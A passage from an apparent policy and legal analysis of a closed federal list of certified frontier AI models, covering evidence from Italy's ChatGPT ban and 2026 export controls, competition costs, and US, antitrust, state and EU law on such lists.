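David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. Their first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), covered about 8,000 users and became known for finding that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days. That figure counts only releases of finished software by users who belonged to an organisation. Their broader measures of output showed no significant change.

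The 2024 paper, which replaced the first one, covered more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared four working days before the ban with four after it. They found that the ban had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, although Italians closed fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers produced slightly more without ChatGPT, possibly because they no longer spent time on its faulty code.

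Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal over four months and reached a different result for beginners. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4% and the uptake of new programming languages by 8.4%, and beginners' productivity fell most. I would give more weight to the longer study on lasting harm, since four days is very short for a software project, but beginners may have done better in the first few days than in the following weeks.

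Many Italians tried to get around the block. On the first working day, searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make users appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale. Use of hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides where users are, rose by about 9% over the week. But Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many employers forbid such tools on work devices, and Bonabi and colleagues conclude that neither VPNs nor a switch to other models much affected their results. The ban reduced output for a month, so it is unlikely that everyone evaded it easily.

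The ban thus gives the fifth premise some support. Blocking a hosted model keeps many ordinary users away from it, with some harm to their work. But this was an easy case, because Italians could still lawfully use Claude, Bard and GitHub Copilot. A closed list would rule out every uncertified substitute.

### What customers did without Fable 5

When export controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June 2026, Anthropic's other models stayed available. The best public data on what customers did next come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models and publishes how many tokens (pieces of words) each one handles.

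| Developer | Share of OpenRouter traffic, 9–15 June | Share, 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | Almost none | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek | 24.5% | 22.1% |
| Google | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 2.9% | 4.5% |

*Quantitative Analysis*, the source of these figures, attributes Anthropic's loss mainly to GLM, a family of Chinese open-weight models. This is uncertain because Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order, and a cheap new model would have gained customers anyway. GLM gained more than twice what Anthropic lost, so much of its growth came from other developers. Anthropic's traffic fell by only about 5%, from 5.95 trillion to 5.63 trillion tokens a week, which suggests that most of its customers kept using its other models.

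Few customers had come to depend on Fable in three days. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports that even a month after its launch, Fable accounted for only 6% of Anthropic tokens and 11% of Anthropic spending in data from the payments company Ramp. Ramp's index uses billing data from 70,000 companies, according to the software developer Simon Willison, who thinks Fable's price made it less popular. Withdrawing the model that most companies use every day would be much harder on customers.

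### Unlisted models from abroad

American companies were moving to Chinese models well before June. Chinese models overtook American ones on the OpenRouter platform around 19 March 2026, according to JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-July they handled 58% of the tokens American firms sent through the platform. In the week to 22 November, Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. OpenRouter's figures overstate their share of the wider market, since many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

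Price is the main reason users choose Chinese open-source models. In The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, an OpenRouter employee put the saving at 60% to 90%. The saving per task depends on how many tokens a model uses. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens on tasks for which GPT-5.5 used 16,000. If GLM-5.2's price per token were 60% lower, it would cost about 5% more per task than GPT-5.5. If the price were 90% lower, it would cost about 74% less.

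A closed list would force many of these companies to switch back unless the Chinese models were certified. Most would probably comply, because buying a model through a cloud service leaves invoices, and their lawyers would not want to defend the use of an illegal supplier. As with delisted open weights, the people who evaded the rule would mainly be those running downloaded copies on their own machines, including criminals.

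How much protection remains depends on how far unlisted models lag behind listed ones. In May 2026 CAISI estimated that Chinese models trailed the leading American ones by about eight months, averaged over cybersecurity, software, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning. If that gap still holds, then in about August 2027 anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's best American ones, whatever the American list contains. The gap in cybersecurity alone could be shorter or longer.

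For those eight months, a closed list could still keep the strongest hosted models from criminals, because their developers can check who is using them. The list could also reduce the American lead. If each American model waited 30 days for certification while Chinese developers released theirs immediately, the gap for customers abroad would be about seven months. A 90-day wait would cut it to five. Foreign customers wouldn't be subject to the American list, so some would switch, and those sales would help pay for the next Chinese model.

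### Lists that bind only the government

Governments can restrict their own purchases at much lower cost. The China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October 2026, would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on those models. In November the bill was with the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee, according to MeriTalk.

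This would be a negative list, barring models because of where they come from. An agency could buy an untested American model but not a Chinese one that had passed every test. It is reasonable to consider a model's origin if the concern is espionage or a hidden flaw planted by the developer, but it is little help in judging whether a criminal could use the model to attack a power station.

A government purchasing list of certified models would address safety more directly. Enforcement is easier than in the open market because the government controls its own devices and can write conditions into contracts. The main difficulty is software built on someone else's model. A supplier could retrain a barred model slightly and sell it under a new name, so agencies would have to require suppliers to declare which models their products are built on, and then check some of those declarations.

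An approved list for government purchases can influence developers who also sell to private buyers. Makers of encryption software wait in the long queue for FIPS 140 validation to keep their federal customers. An AI developer that strengthens its safeguards to win government contracts might well sell the same version to everyone. However, private buyers, including criminals, could still buy models that are not on the list.

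### Who can afford a certificate

Testing a model costs roughly the same whether ten people use it or ten million. If a review costs $3 million and a developer needs two a year, the developer pays $6 million a year.

| Developer's annual revenue | Reviews as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.03% |
| $500 million | 1.2% |
| $20 million | 30% |

The smallest developer would also suffer most from delay, since it may have only one product and a few months' cash. Larger companies can therefore gain from a rule that costs them money, provided it costs their rivals more in proportion. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), a study of more than 27,000 websites by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, offers some evidence from European privacy law. In the week after the EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation, websites used 15% fewer outside technology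 suppliers for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, so the advantage for large companies may not last.

Legislators usually exempt small developers, as the July FRONTIER Act does with its thresholds for revenue and spending. This works when the law requires developers to hire a tester, but it works badly with a closed list. If exempt developers may sell unlisted models, the list no longer blocks every unapproved model, and an efficient small developer could lawfully release a dangerous one. If they may sell only listed models, the exemption is worthless to them. Screening every model with a cheap test, and fully reviewing only those that show dangerous abilities, would avoid this problem. Government could pay for the screening.

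Any size threshold also discourages companies just below it from growing. A developer with revenue of $4.9 billion might delay a product, or move part of its business into a separate company, to avoid crossing a $5 billion threshold. The law can count affiliated companies together, but it can't easily remove the incentive to delay a product.

Certification can help newcomers too. When buyers can't judge safety, they tend to stay with well-known developers, and a credible certificate gives an unknown developer a way to compete. This requires affordable tests and a standard that incumbents don't control. An advisory list can provide the same benefit without shutting out newcomers who fail to get a certificate.

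### If only a few companies train frontier models anyway

Supporters of a closed list can reply that it would do little harm to competition, because there is little to begin with. The five or so American companies large enough to need an IVO under the July bill could easily afford certification, since reviews at $6 million a year would add less than 0.2% to what each spends on AI. The need for computing power and scarce staff already keeps start-ups out of this business.

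The reply is convincing for companies that train the largest models from scratch, but much weaker for everyone else a closed list would affect. Thousands of companies adapt existing models, and they could need a certificate for every adapted version if the list treated each one as a new product. Much of the price competition on OpenRouter also comes from developers outside the American five.

Paying for tests is a particular problem for open-weight developers. If one cloud company spent $3 million to certify an open-weight model, its competitors could host the same certified file without paying. Each company would prefer to wait for another to pay, and perhaps none would. A shared fee or a public fund could solve this, but neither would help an open-weight model that failed because anyone can remove its safeguards. A strict list might leave buyers with only hosted models from a handful of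 companies.

The cost to buyers could far exceed the testing fees. Suppose buyers spend $50 billion a year on models, and a closed list removes cheap competitors and raises prices by 10%. If buyers then use 10% less, they pay about $4.5 billion more for what they still use. Most of that is a transfer to the remaining developers rather than a loss to society. The loss from useful work that people no longer do is about $250 million (half of 10% × 10% × $50 billion), or more if prices were already well above costs.

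The earlier worked example gave a net benefit of about $100 million per model reviewed, or $2 billion a year for 20 models, when a dangerous model would do $100 billion of damage. The $250 million cost of lost competition would not overturn that result. For disasters near the bills' $1 billion threshold, review already cost more than it gained, and the lost competition would widen the shortfall. Neither the $2 billion nor the $250 million includes the improvements that the missing competitors would have made. Those improvements could matter more than the higher prices, but nobody can observe them once the competitors have gone.

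## Whether American law allows access to be limited to listed models

The benefits and drawbacks of a closed list matter only if courts let it take effect. Suppose Congress passes a Listing Act that forbids anyone to release a frontier model that isn't on a federal list. The Secretary of Commerce keeps the list, and a model goes on it once a licensed private tester certifies that it meets published standards on cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. The developer of Heron, a model without a certificate, sues.

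Congress can regulate commerce between the states, and developers sell frontier models nationwide, so there is little doubt that Congress has the power to pass such a law. The serious challenges concern free speech, users' rights and the power given to private testers. No American court has ruled on a law like this, so any forecast has to rely on older cases about films, encryption, coal and horse racing.

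### Whether a model is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. To rely on it, Heron's developer must show that the Listing Act restricts speech. Whether it does may differ for Heron's weights, its outputs, and the code that trains and runs it.

Code that people can read has the strongest claim to protection as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish an encryption program, but federal rules required an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that his source code was expression, because programmers use code to explain ideas to each other, and that the licensing scheme was unlawful. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never issued another, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. In *Junger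 v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is speech but told judges to also consider what the code does. The Second Circuit took the same approach in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), when it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It treated the program as speech but found that the order targeted what the program did when someone ran it.

Weights are harder to classify than code. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that training code resembles Bernstein's program but weights do not, because nobody discusses an idea by exchanging trillions of numbers. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose architecture may be expressive although its lift shafts and fire exits are not. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, likewise regards weights mainly as instructions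 to a machine. That doesn't settle the matter, because the *Corley* court held that a program doesn't lose protection merely because it instructs a computer. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues more persuasively that a rule against dangerous weights targets what they enable people to do, not any message. Another Lawfare essay takes the opposite view, describing language models as models of expressive activity with a claim to the strongest protection.

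If Heron stays on its developer's servers, customers never receive the weights, so the free-speech argument is about the model's outputs. The best-known ruling is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by a mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after exchanging messages with a companion chatbot for months. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive it, the Free Speech Center reported. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court will review either point. Also in May 2025, a Georgia judge in *Walters v. OpenAI* dismissed a radio host's defamation claim over a false story by ChatGPT. She applied the rules for human publishers without deciding whether the output was speech.

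Dobson Santiago (2026), in *The Listener's First Amendment*, thinks judges should focus on the rights of a chatbot's users rather than on whether the chatbot has rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office for foreign communist propaganda before it would be delivered. The recipients won even though the foreign governments that sent the material had doubtful rights, and a chatbot's users could win on the same reasoning. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that developers have a claim too. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) protected social media companies' choices about which posts to show, and Barthold sees the same kind of editorial choice in selecting training data and setting a model's guardrails.

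Without a limit, these arguments would turn nearly every rule about chatbots into a speech case. Dobson Santiago would therefore treat rules about how a system works differently from rules about the ideas it conveys, but concedes that a chatbot's design and its words are often the same thing. A court would probably avoid the question by assuming that the Listing Act burdens some protected speech and asking whether the government has a good enough reason for that burden. The Supreme Court took this approach in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025).

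### How good the government's reason must be

The required reason depends on how the court classifies the rule.

| The court sees the rule as | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| Content-neutral, meaning aimed at something other than the message | The rule serves an important interest and burdens little more speech than necessary (intermediate scrutiny) |
| Content-based, meaning aimed at certain subjects or views | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest (strict scrutiny) |
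| An order that stops a particular publication | Publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm |

Mark and Scher expect a licensing scheme for AI to contain both content-neutral and content-based rules. Judges could treat a test of whether Heron can take over a network as content-neutral, because it measures what Heron does. In a biology test, graders read Heron's answers, so the developer would argue that the government is refusing to list Heron because of the content of those answers. Courts would almost certainly strike down a standard like China's, which grades answers on political subjects.

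*TikTok v. Garland* is the government's best recent precedent. Congress had barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices unanimously upheld the law, even though about 170 million Americans used the app. They applied intermediate scrutiny because the law's main purpose was to stop China from collecting Americans' data, and they accepted Congress's prediction of a harm that hadn't yet happened. Supporters of the Listing Act also have to rely on a prediction of harm, since no frontier model has caused a catastrophe.

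The TikTok case has limits as a precedent. The justices stressed that their ruling was narrow and relied heavily on a foreign adversary's control of the app, while Heron's developer is American. Congress had also investigated TikTok for years before acting, whereas a closed list bars models that nobody has examined. TikTok could have continued unchanged under a new owner, but Heron's developer may have no way to pass the tests.

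If the court applied strict scrutiny instead, the government would rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). A charity wanted to teach designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, and the Supreme Court let Congress forbid it without proof that the groups were about to attack anyone. Mark and Scher think this reasoning would cover AI help with biological weapons, but that some judges would find loss of control over AI too abstract.

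The government's bigger difficulty would be showing that a closed list is narrowly tailored. Most of the models that such a list delays are harmless, and the developer could point to a milder alternative, the emergency order in the July FRONTIER Act, which stops only models that officials have found dangerous. The government would have to show that such orders come too late. Its best example is open weights, which nobody can recall after release. The argument is much weaker for a hosted model, which officials can switch off within hours.

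The government would probably win under intermediate scrutiny if Congress had gathered good evidence and kept the list to a few very capable models. Under strict scrutiny either side could win, and a court would probably strike down a list covering every chatbot.

### Approval before publication

American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to speak, which lawyers call prior restraints. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner had been convicted of showing a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that the censors would have approved the film. The Supreme Court still reversed the conviction, because the law required exhibitors to go to court themselves to challenge a rejection and didn't ensure a prompt decision.

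Under *Freedman*, a censor must, within a short, fixed period, either grant the licence or go to court and prove that the speech is unprotected. The court must also rule quickly. If these safeguards apply to the Listing Act, a harmless Heron is in the same position as the film in *Freedman*, and its developer could challenge the procedure without showing that Heron would have passed.

The government would respond by citing *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned permits for large events in parks. The Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit scheme doesn't need the *Freedman* safeguards, but it must have standards clear enough to limit officials' discretion and let a court review their decisions. A rule against "unacceptable danger" with no further detail might fail even this test, but a rule that specifies the tasks and the pass mark should meet it.

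Mark and Scher conclude that courts would probably allow AI licensing if the scheme sets clear standards, requires quick decisions, lets applicants go to court and puts the burden of proof on the government. They think a law that classifies AI research as secret would be much harder to defend. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. A Listing Act should therefore leave people free to write about Heron, including its faults.

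Byrne (2026), in *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, objects to the whole approach. Byrne, a lawyer who represents American companies against foreign internet regulators, compares outside AI evaluators with the organisations that pressed social networks to remove posts. Dario Amodei has defended evaluators inside AI companies by pointing to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Byrne replies that accounting fraud isn't a constitutional right but speech is. This argument is strong against evaluators who judge opinions but much weaker against a test of whether a model can break into a network, which no one has a constitutional right to do.

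A prior-restraint challenge would therefore be strong against a list with vague criteria or no deadlines, and fairly weak against one with clear criteria and deadlines. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing of weights, although it is unclear whether weights are speech. That seems sensible, since including the protections would be a much smaller burden than having the statute struck down.

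Requiring developers to publish safety reports to have their models listed raises a separate issue, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe California as an early test case for such requirements. Requiring a confidential report to a tester would be easier to defend than requiring a public statement on a disputed subject.

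### Users who want an unlisted model

A hospital or a researcher might claim a right of their own to use Heron. In *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007), dying patients sought experimental drugs that had passed only the first stage of human trials. A three-judge panel sided with them in 2006, but the full appeals court in Washington reversed that decision by eight votes to two, finding no fundamental right to unapproved drugs in American history or tradition. The government therefore needed only a rational basis for its rule, and protecting patients from unsafe drugs was clearly one.

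Patients with no other hope lost on this theory, so a company that wants a better programming assistant has almost no chance of winning on it. A claimant has to show a deeply rooted right, and the absence of earlier regulation doesn't create one. It would therefore not be enough for the company to argue that software, unlike drugs, has no long tradition of government approval in the United States.

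The right to receive information is a better argument, although courts haven't always taken it seriously. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to suspend the account of a man accused of stalking and death threats. OpenAI cited *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept sex offenders off social media. According to The Gold Report's *Big Tech Takes a Surprising Stand for Free Speech*, the judge issued the order without considering the First Amendment or hearing from the man. A temporary order about one dangerous person is weak evidence for how judges would treat millions of ordinary users. Those users would also have other listed models, which weakens their claim but may not defeat it.

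### Private testers with public power

Under the Listing Act, a private tester can keep Heron off the market by refusing a certificate. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and executive power to the president, so courts limit how much of either a private body may hold. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and the miners set wages and hours for the whole industry. The justices objected particularly to giving companies power over smaller producers whose interests conflicted with their own. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a new scheme in which the industry proposed prices and a government commission set them.

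In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed by six votes to three that private bodies may help a federal agency do its work. The case concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. A private company estimates how much phone companies must contribute, and the majority accepted this because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision.

Lower courts have disagreed about how closely the government must supervise private regulators. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to write and enforce rules for horse racing. The Fifth Circuit struck down the law in 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission couldn't change the authority's rules, and Congress gave the commission that power within weeks. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the authority's power to write rules but still objected to its power to investigate and punish, while the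 Sixth and Eighth Circuits upheld the amended law. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the Fifth and Eighth Circuits to reconsider their rulings in light of *Consumers' Research*.

FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator that Demis Hassabis has proposed as a model for AI, lost part of a similar case. It tried to expel a firm called Alpine Securities before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. In November 2024 the appeals court in Washington held that this was probably unconstitutional, since Alpine could go out of business before any government official had reviewed its case. The ruling was preliminary and did not affect FINRA's other powers.

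Heron's developer would rely on the *Alpine* case, because refusing a certificate works like an expulsion and the Listing Act as described gives officials no role in the refusal. This is the Act's weakest provision, but also the easiest to repair. Congress could let testers recommend and have the Secretary decide, or let a refused developer appeal to the Secretary and get an answer within a couple of weeks. If officials approved every recommendation unread, the developer could argue that the tester was still really making the decision. A standards body run by developers would also face the objection from *Carter Coal*, because its members would be judging their competitors.

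### Agency powers and fair procedure

Courts also ask whether Congress gave an agency the power it uses. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political importance. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The Commerce Department therefore couldn't create a closed list under its general powers to set standards or protect security. The Listing Act avoids this problem by putting the prohibition in the statute.

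Speed is harder to secure by statute. Mark and Scher consider administrative procedure the largest obstacle to approval rules, because an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and answer them before the rule takes effect. That can take a year or more, and by then the tests in the rule may be too easy. Congress could put the dangers to test for in the statute and let officials update the test methods through a shorter procedure. If Congress let private testers change the pass mark on their own, the Listing Act would again raise the *Carter Coal* problem.

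A developer whose model is already listed has another protection, because the government may not take away property without due process, and a licence to sell a product often counts as property once someone holds it. Delisting Heron would therefore normally require notice and a chance to reply, although in an emergency officials could delist the model first and hold the hearing soon afterwards. An applicant has a weaker claim because it does not yet hold a listing. Mark and Scher advise legislators to state exactly what a developer is entitled to, and when.

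### Export controls in place of a statute

In June 2026 the administration kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market without a Listing Act. It used export law, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The department's letter required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of the models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that the department has regularly sent such "is informed" letters about semiconductor sales to China, but never one this broad.

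The department's letter covered foreigners of every nationality, but it cited a rule about military-intelligence users in only a few countries, such as Russia and China, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The letter also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology.

The government relied on the concept of a deemed export to cover foreigners inside the United States. Under the export regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil has exported it to that person's home country. "Release" means revealing the technology itself. Someone who types a question into Fable sees an answer but never the weights, the architecture or the code. The department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it doesn't count potential access to technology as a release.

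The government's best reply is that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review doubts this argument because people can also work backwards from object code (the form of a program that a computer runs) to source code, yet the deemed-export rule still excludes object code.

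*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers another theory, that a model's answers count as controlled technology when they contain information needed to build a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Just Security agrees that frontier models can probably produce controlled technical information, but finds the rules ill-suited to systems that answer anonymous users without limit. The theory could justify blocking some answers, but to justify blocking all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was the fact in dispute.

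Rozenshtein finds export law a plausible framework, with the clearest case for applying it to model weights, but doubts that it covers remote use. The House of Representatives seems to have shared that doubt, since it passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. Export law is also a poor basis for a closed list because it restricts foreigners. Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality. A developer that could check would have been free to keep serving American criminals.

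No judge has ruled on the June letter. Legion LegalTech, a company that had built its platform on Fable, sued on 23 June. Legion argued in its complaint, quoted by War on the Rocks, that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". It also relied on the Berman Amendment, which protects the exchange of informational materials from the president's emergency economic powers. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Short restrictions are difficult to challenge because the order can end before a court reaches the merits.

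The export statute makes a challenge harder still, because it exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. Challengers must argue that the department acted entirely outside the statute or violated the Constitution. Other agencies provide little check either. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had preceded the letter and that the law didn't require one.

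### Requests that are hard to refuse

OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in response to a request, not an order. Officials may make requests of companies and try to persuade them, but may not use threats to suppress speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent booksellers' suppliers lists of publications it considered unsuitable for the young, thanked them in advance for cooperating and mentioned that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited the suppliers to ask what they had done. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Supreme Court held that it was running a system of informal censorship.

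In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously applied the same rule to a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to cut ties with the National Rifle Association. Judges consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the company, and whether the company understood the message as a threat. The administration had plenty of power over OpenAI, and it had just taken Anthropic's best models off the market. But no public evidence shows that an official threatened OpenAI, and a request to delay a hacking tool isn't obviously an attempt to suppress ideas.

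OpenAI could have sued but preferred to cooperate. A customer who sued would struggle to show that the government, rather than OpenAI, had caused the delay. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users who blamed officials for the removal of their posts lost because they lacked similar proof. A lawsuit over GPT-5.6 would probably fail on the known facts, although a threatening email from an official could change that.

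A company has a better case if officials punish it for its opinions. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told every agency to stop using its technology. In a preliminary ruling on 26 March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked both measures and said they appeared to be "classic First Amendment retaliation", according to *Government Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'* (Brown, 2026). The administration kept defending the label in court, according to the Center for American Progress.

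Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose which AI products it uses. That supports a purchasing list, as long as officials don't keep a model off it to punish the developer's views. The case also shows why selective enforcement is legally dangerous. EFF, a digital-rights group that fought the encryption controls of the 1990s, points out that the June export controls did not cover other models with similar hacking abilities. Nobody has proved that the June letter was retaliation, but a rule covering every model above a stated level of ability would have made that accusation much harder to sustain.

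The Center for American Progress worries that officials could quietly demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of its release. Such a demand would be unconstitutional, but only the developer and the officials would know about it.

### A list run by the industry

The First Amendment and the limits on delegation apply to government, so the leading developers might set up a list themselves. If five of them wrote a standard, funded a testing body and persuaded the big cloud companies to host only listed models, they would risk violating the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Byrne sees the same problem in Amodei's plan for companies to coordinate a slowdown, and Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination would need government support.

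*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) closely resembles the imagined scheme. The American Gas Association tested gas burners and put its seal on those it approved. Radiant claimed that the tests weren't objective, that its competitors influenced them, and that gas companies in the association refused to supply gas to any burner without the seal. The Supreme Court let the case proceed. Cloud companies that refused computing power to an unlisted model would be in much the same position as the gas companies. A seal that only informed buyers, who could ignore it, would carry far less legal risk.

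A standards body can also be liable when a company uses its role there to harm a competitor. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive of a company that made boiler safety devices was also vice-chairman of a committee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He helped arrange an official letter suggesting that a competitor's device was unsafe, and his company's salespeople showed it to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable, even though it had gained nothing, because it was best placed to prevent such abuse. An AI standards body would face the same risk if it let a developer's employees interpret a test that a rival had failed.

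In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used private safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic conduit at its annual meeting, and they won by four votes. The steel makers argued that because many governments adopted the code as law, they had merely been lobbying, which antitrust law allows. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the association was private and its members had economic reasons to exclude a competitor.

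These cases don't prohibit private standards. Courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition. A 2004 statute requires this approach for standards bodies and limits the damages against them if they notify the government, but it doesn't give the participating companies the same protection. An industry list with open membership, objective tests, independent judges and no agreement to boycott would probably survive. But without a boycott, the list would be only advisory and could not keep a dangerous model off the market. Congress could solve this by exempting a supervised scheme from antitrust law.

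### Lists kept by the states

A state might pass its own Listing Act, but the First Amendment binds states too, and developers are willing to use it. In July 2026, xAI sued to block a Minnesota ban on tools that digitally undress people in photographs. Masnick and Gellis's blog Techdirt says the law has a good aim but is overbroad and badly drafted.

Developers would also argue that one state may not control a national market. But in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of that pork came from other states. A state list that treated local and outside developers alike would have a reasonable chance of surviving this challenge, at least until Congress acted.

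Congress can override state law whenever it legislates within its powers. A 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked for three years any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, explains that no existing law uses this phrase, so courts would have no precedent for it. But the draft's definition of development included deciding, before deployment, whether a model meets the safety thresholds for deployment. A state that keeps a closed list makes that decision, so the draft would probably have blocked such a list. Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act, which preserves stricter state laws, would leave much more room for one.

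States can also seek a similar result in court. In late September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a judge to bar OpenAI from releasing new models in the state until it had safety guardrails approved by a third party, according to The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk'* (2026). Existing models could stay available. Such an order would impose an approval rule on one company, without the published standard or choice of testers that a statute could provide.

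### Drafting a list that could survive

Congress could make the Listing Act much easier to defend in court, mainly by requiring published criteria for listing. These would limit officials' discretion, and a judge could see from them that the list concerns dangerous abilities and not opinions. The test questions could stay secret. Applying the same criteria to every developer would also make accusations of retaliation harder to support.

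The consequence of missing a deadline must satisfy *Freedman*. If an official can block Heron by doing nothing, the delay becomes a restraint that no judge has approved. The safest rule gives the government, say, 30 days to decide and five more to go to court if it refuses, and lets the developer release the model if the government misses either deadline. The drawback is that models are approved by default whenever reviewers are late.

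Written reasons would let a developer fix its model or contest the finding, and would give the court a basis for review. The five senators who questioned the administration in August also asked about a company's right to submit technical evidence and about protection for its business secrets (U.S. Senate letter). Some reasons would have to stay classified, but the government should expect to defend a refusal mainly with evidence it can disclose, as it did in the TikTok case, where the justices didn't rely on the classified evidence.

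Judicial review also has a drawback for supporters of a closed list, since the government may well lose if it must prove in court that a doubtful model like Heron is dangerous. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring the government to prove only that a model failed a published test and that the test measures a grave danger reasonably well. That is much easier than showing that Heron will cause a disaster, though the government would still have to convince the court that the test is sound.

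## Whether European and trade law allow it

American judges would have to assess a closed list by analogy with cases about films and horse racing, but European judges have ruled directly on positive lists, mostly of pets and food ingredients. They have generally let governments keep these lists, subject to certain conditions. The cases arise because the EU treaties protect the free movement of goods, so a member state that bars a product lawfully sold elsewhere in the EU must justify the ban.

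### Belgium's list of mammals

In December 2001 the Belgian government decreed that people could keep only the mammal species on an official list. The decree exempted zoos, laboratories and owners who could prove they already had the animal, and the minister could approve other keepers individually. A council of animal breeders and a pet-trade association, Andibel, asked Belgium's highest administrative court to annul the decree. The list left out some species that EU wildlife rules allowed people to trade, so the Belgian court asked the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whether EU law permitted the list.

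In the *Andibel* case, the European Court of Justice (2008) held that such a list restricts trade. A state can still justify it by the need to protect animal welfare, human health or native wildlife threatened by escaped animals, even if other states manage with milder rules. The list must meet these conditions:

- The state draws up and amends the list using objective criteria that don't discriminate.
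- The law provides a procedure for adding a species, which is easy to use and takes a reasonable time.
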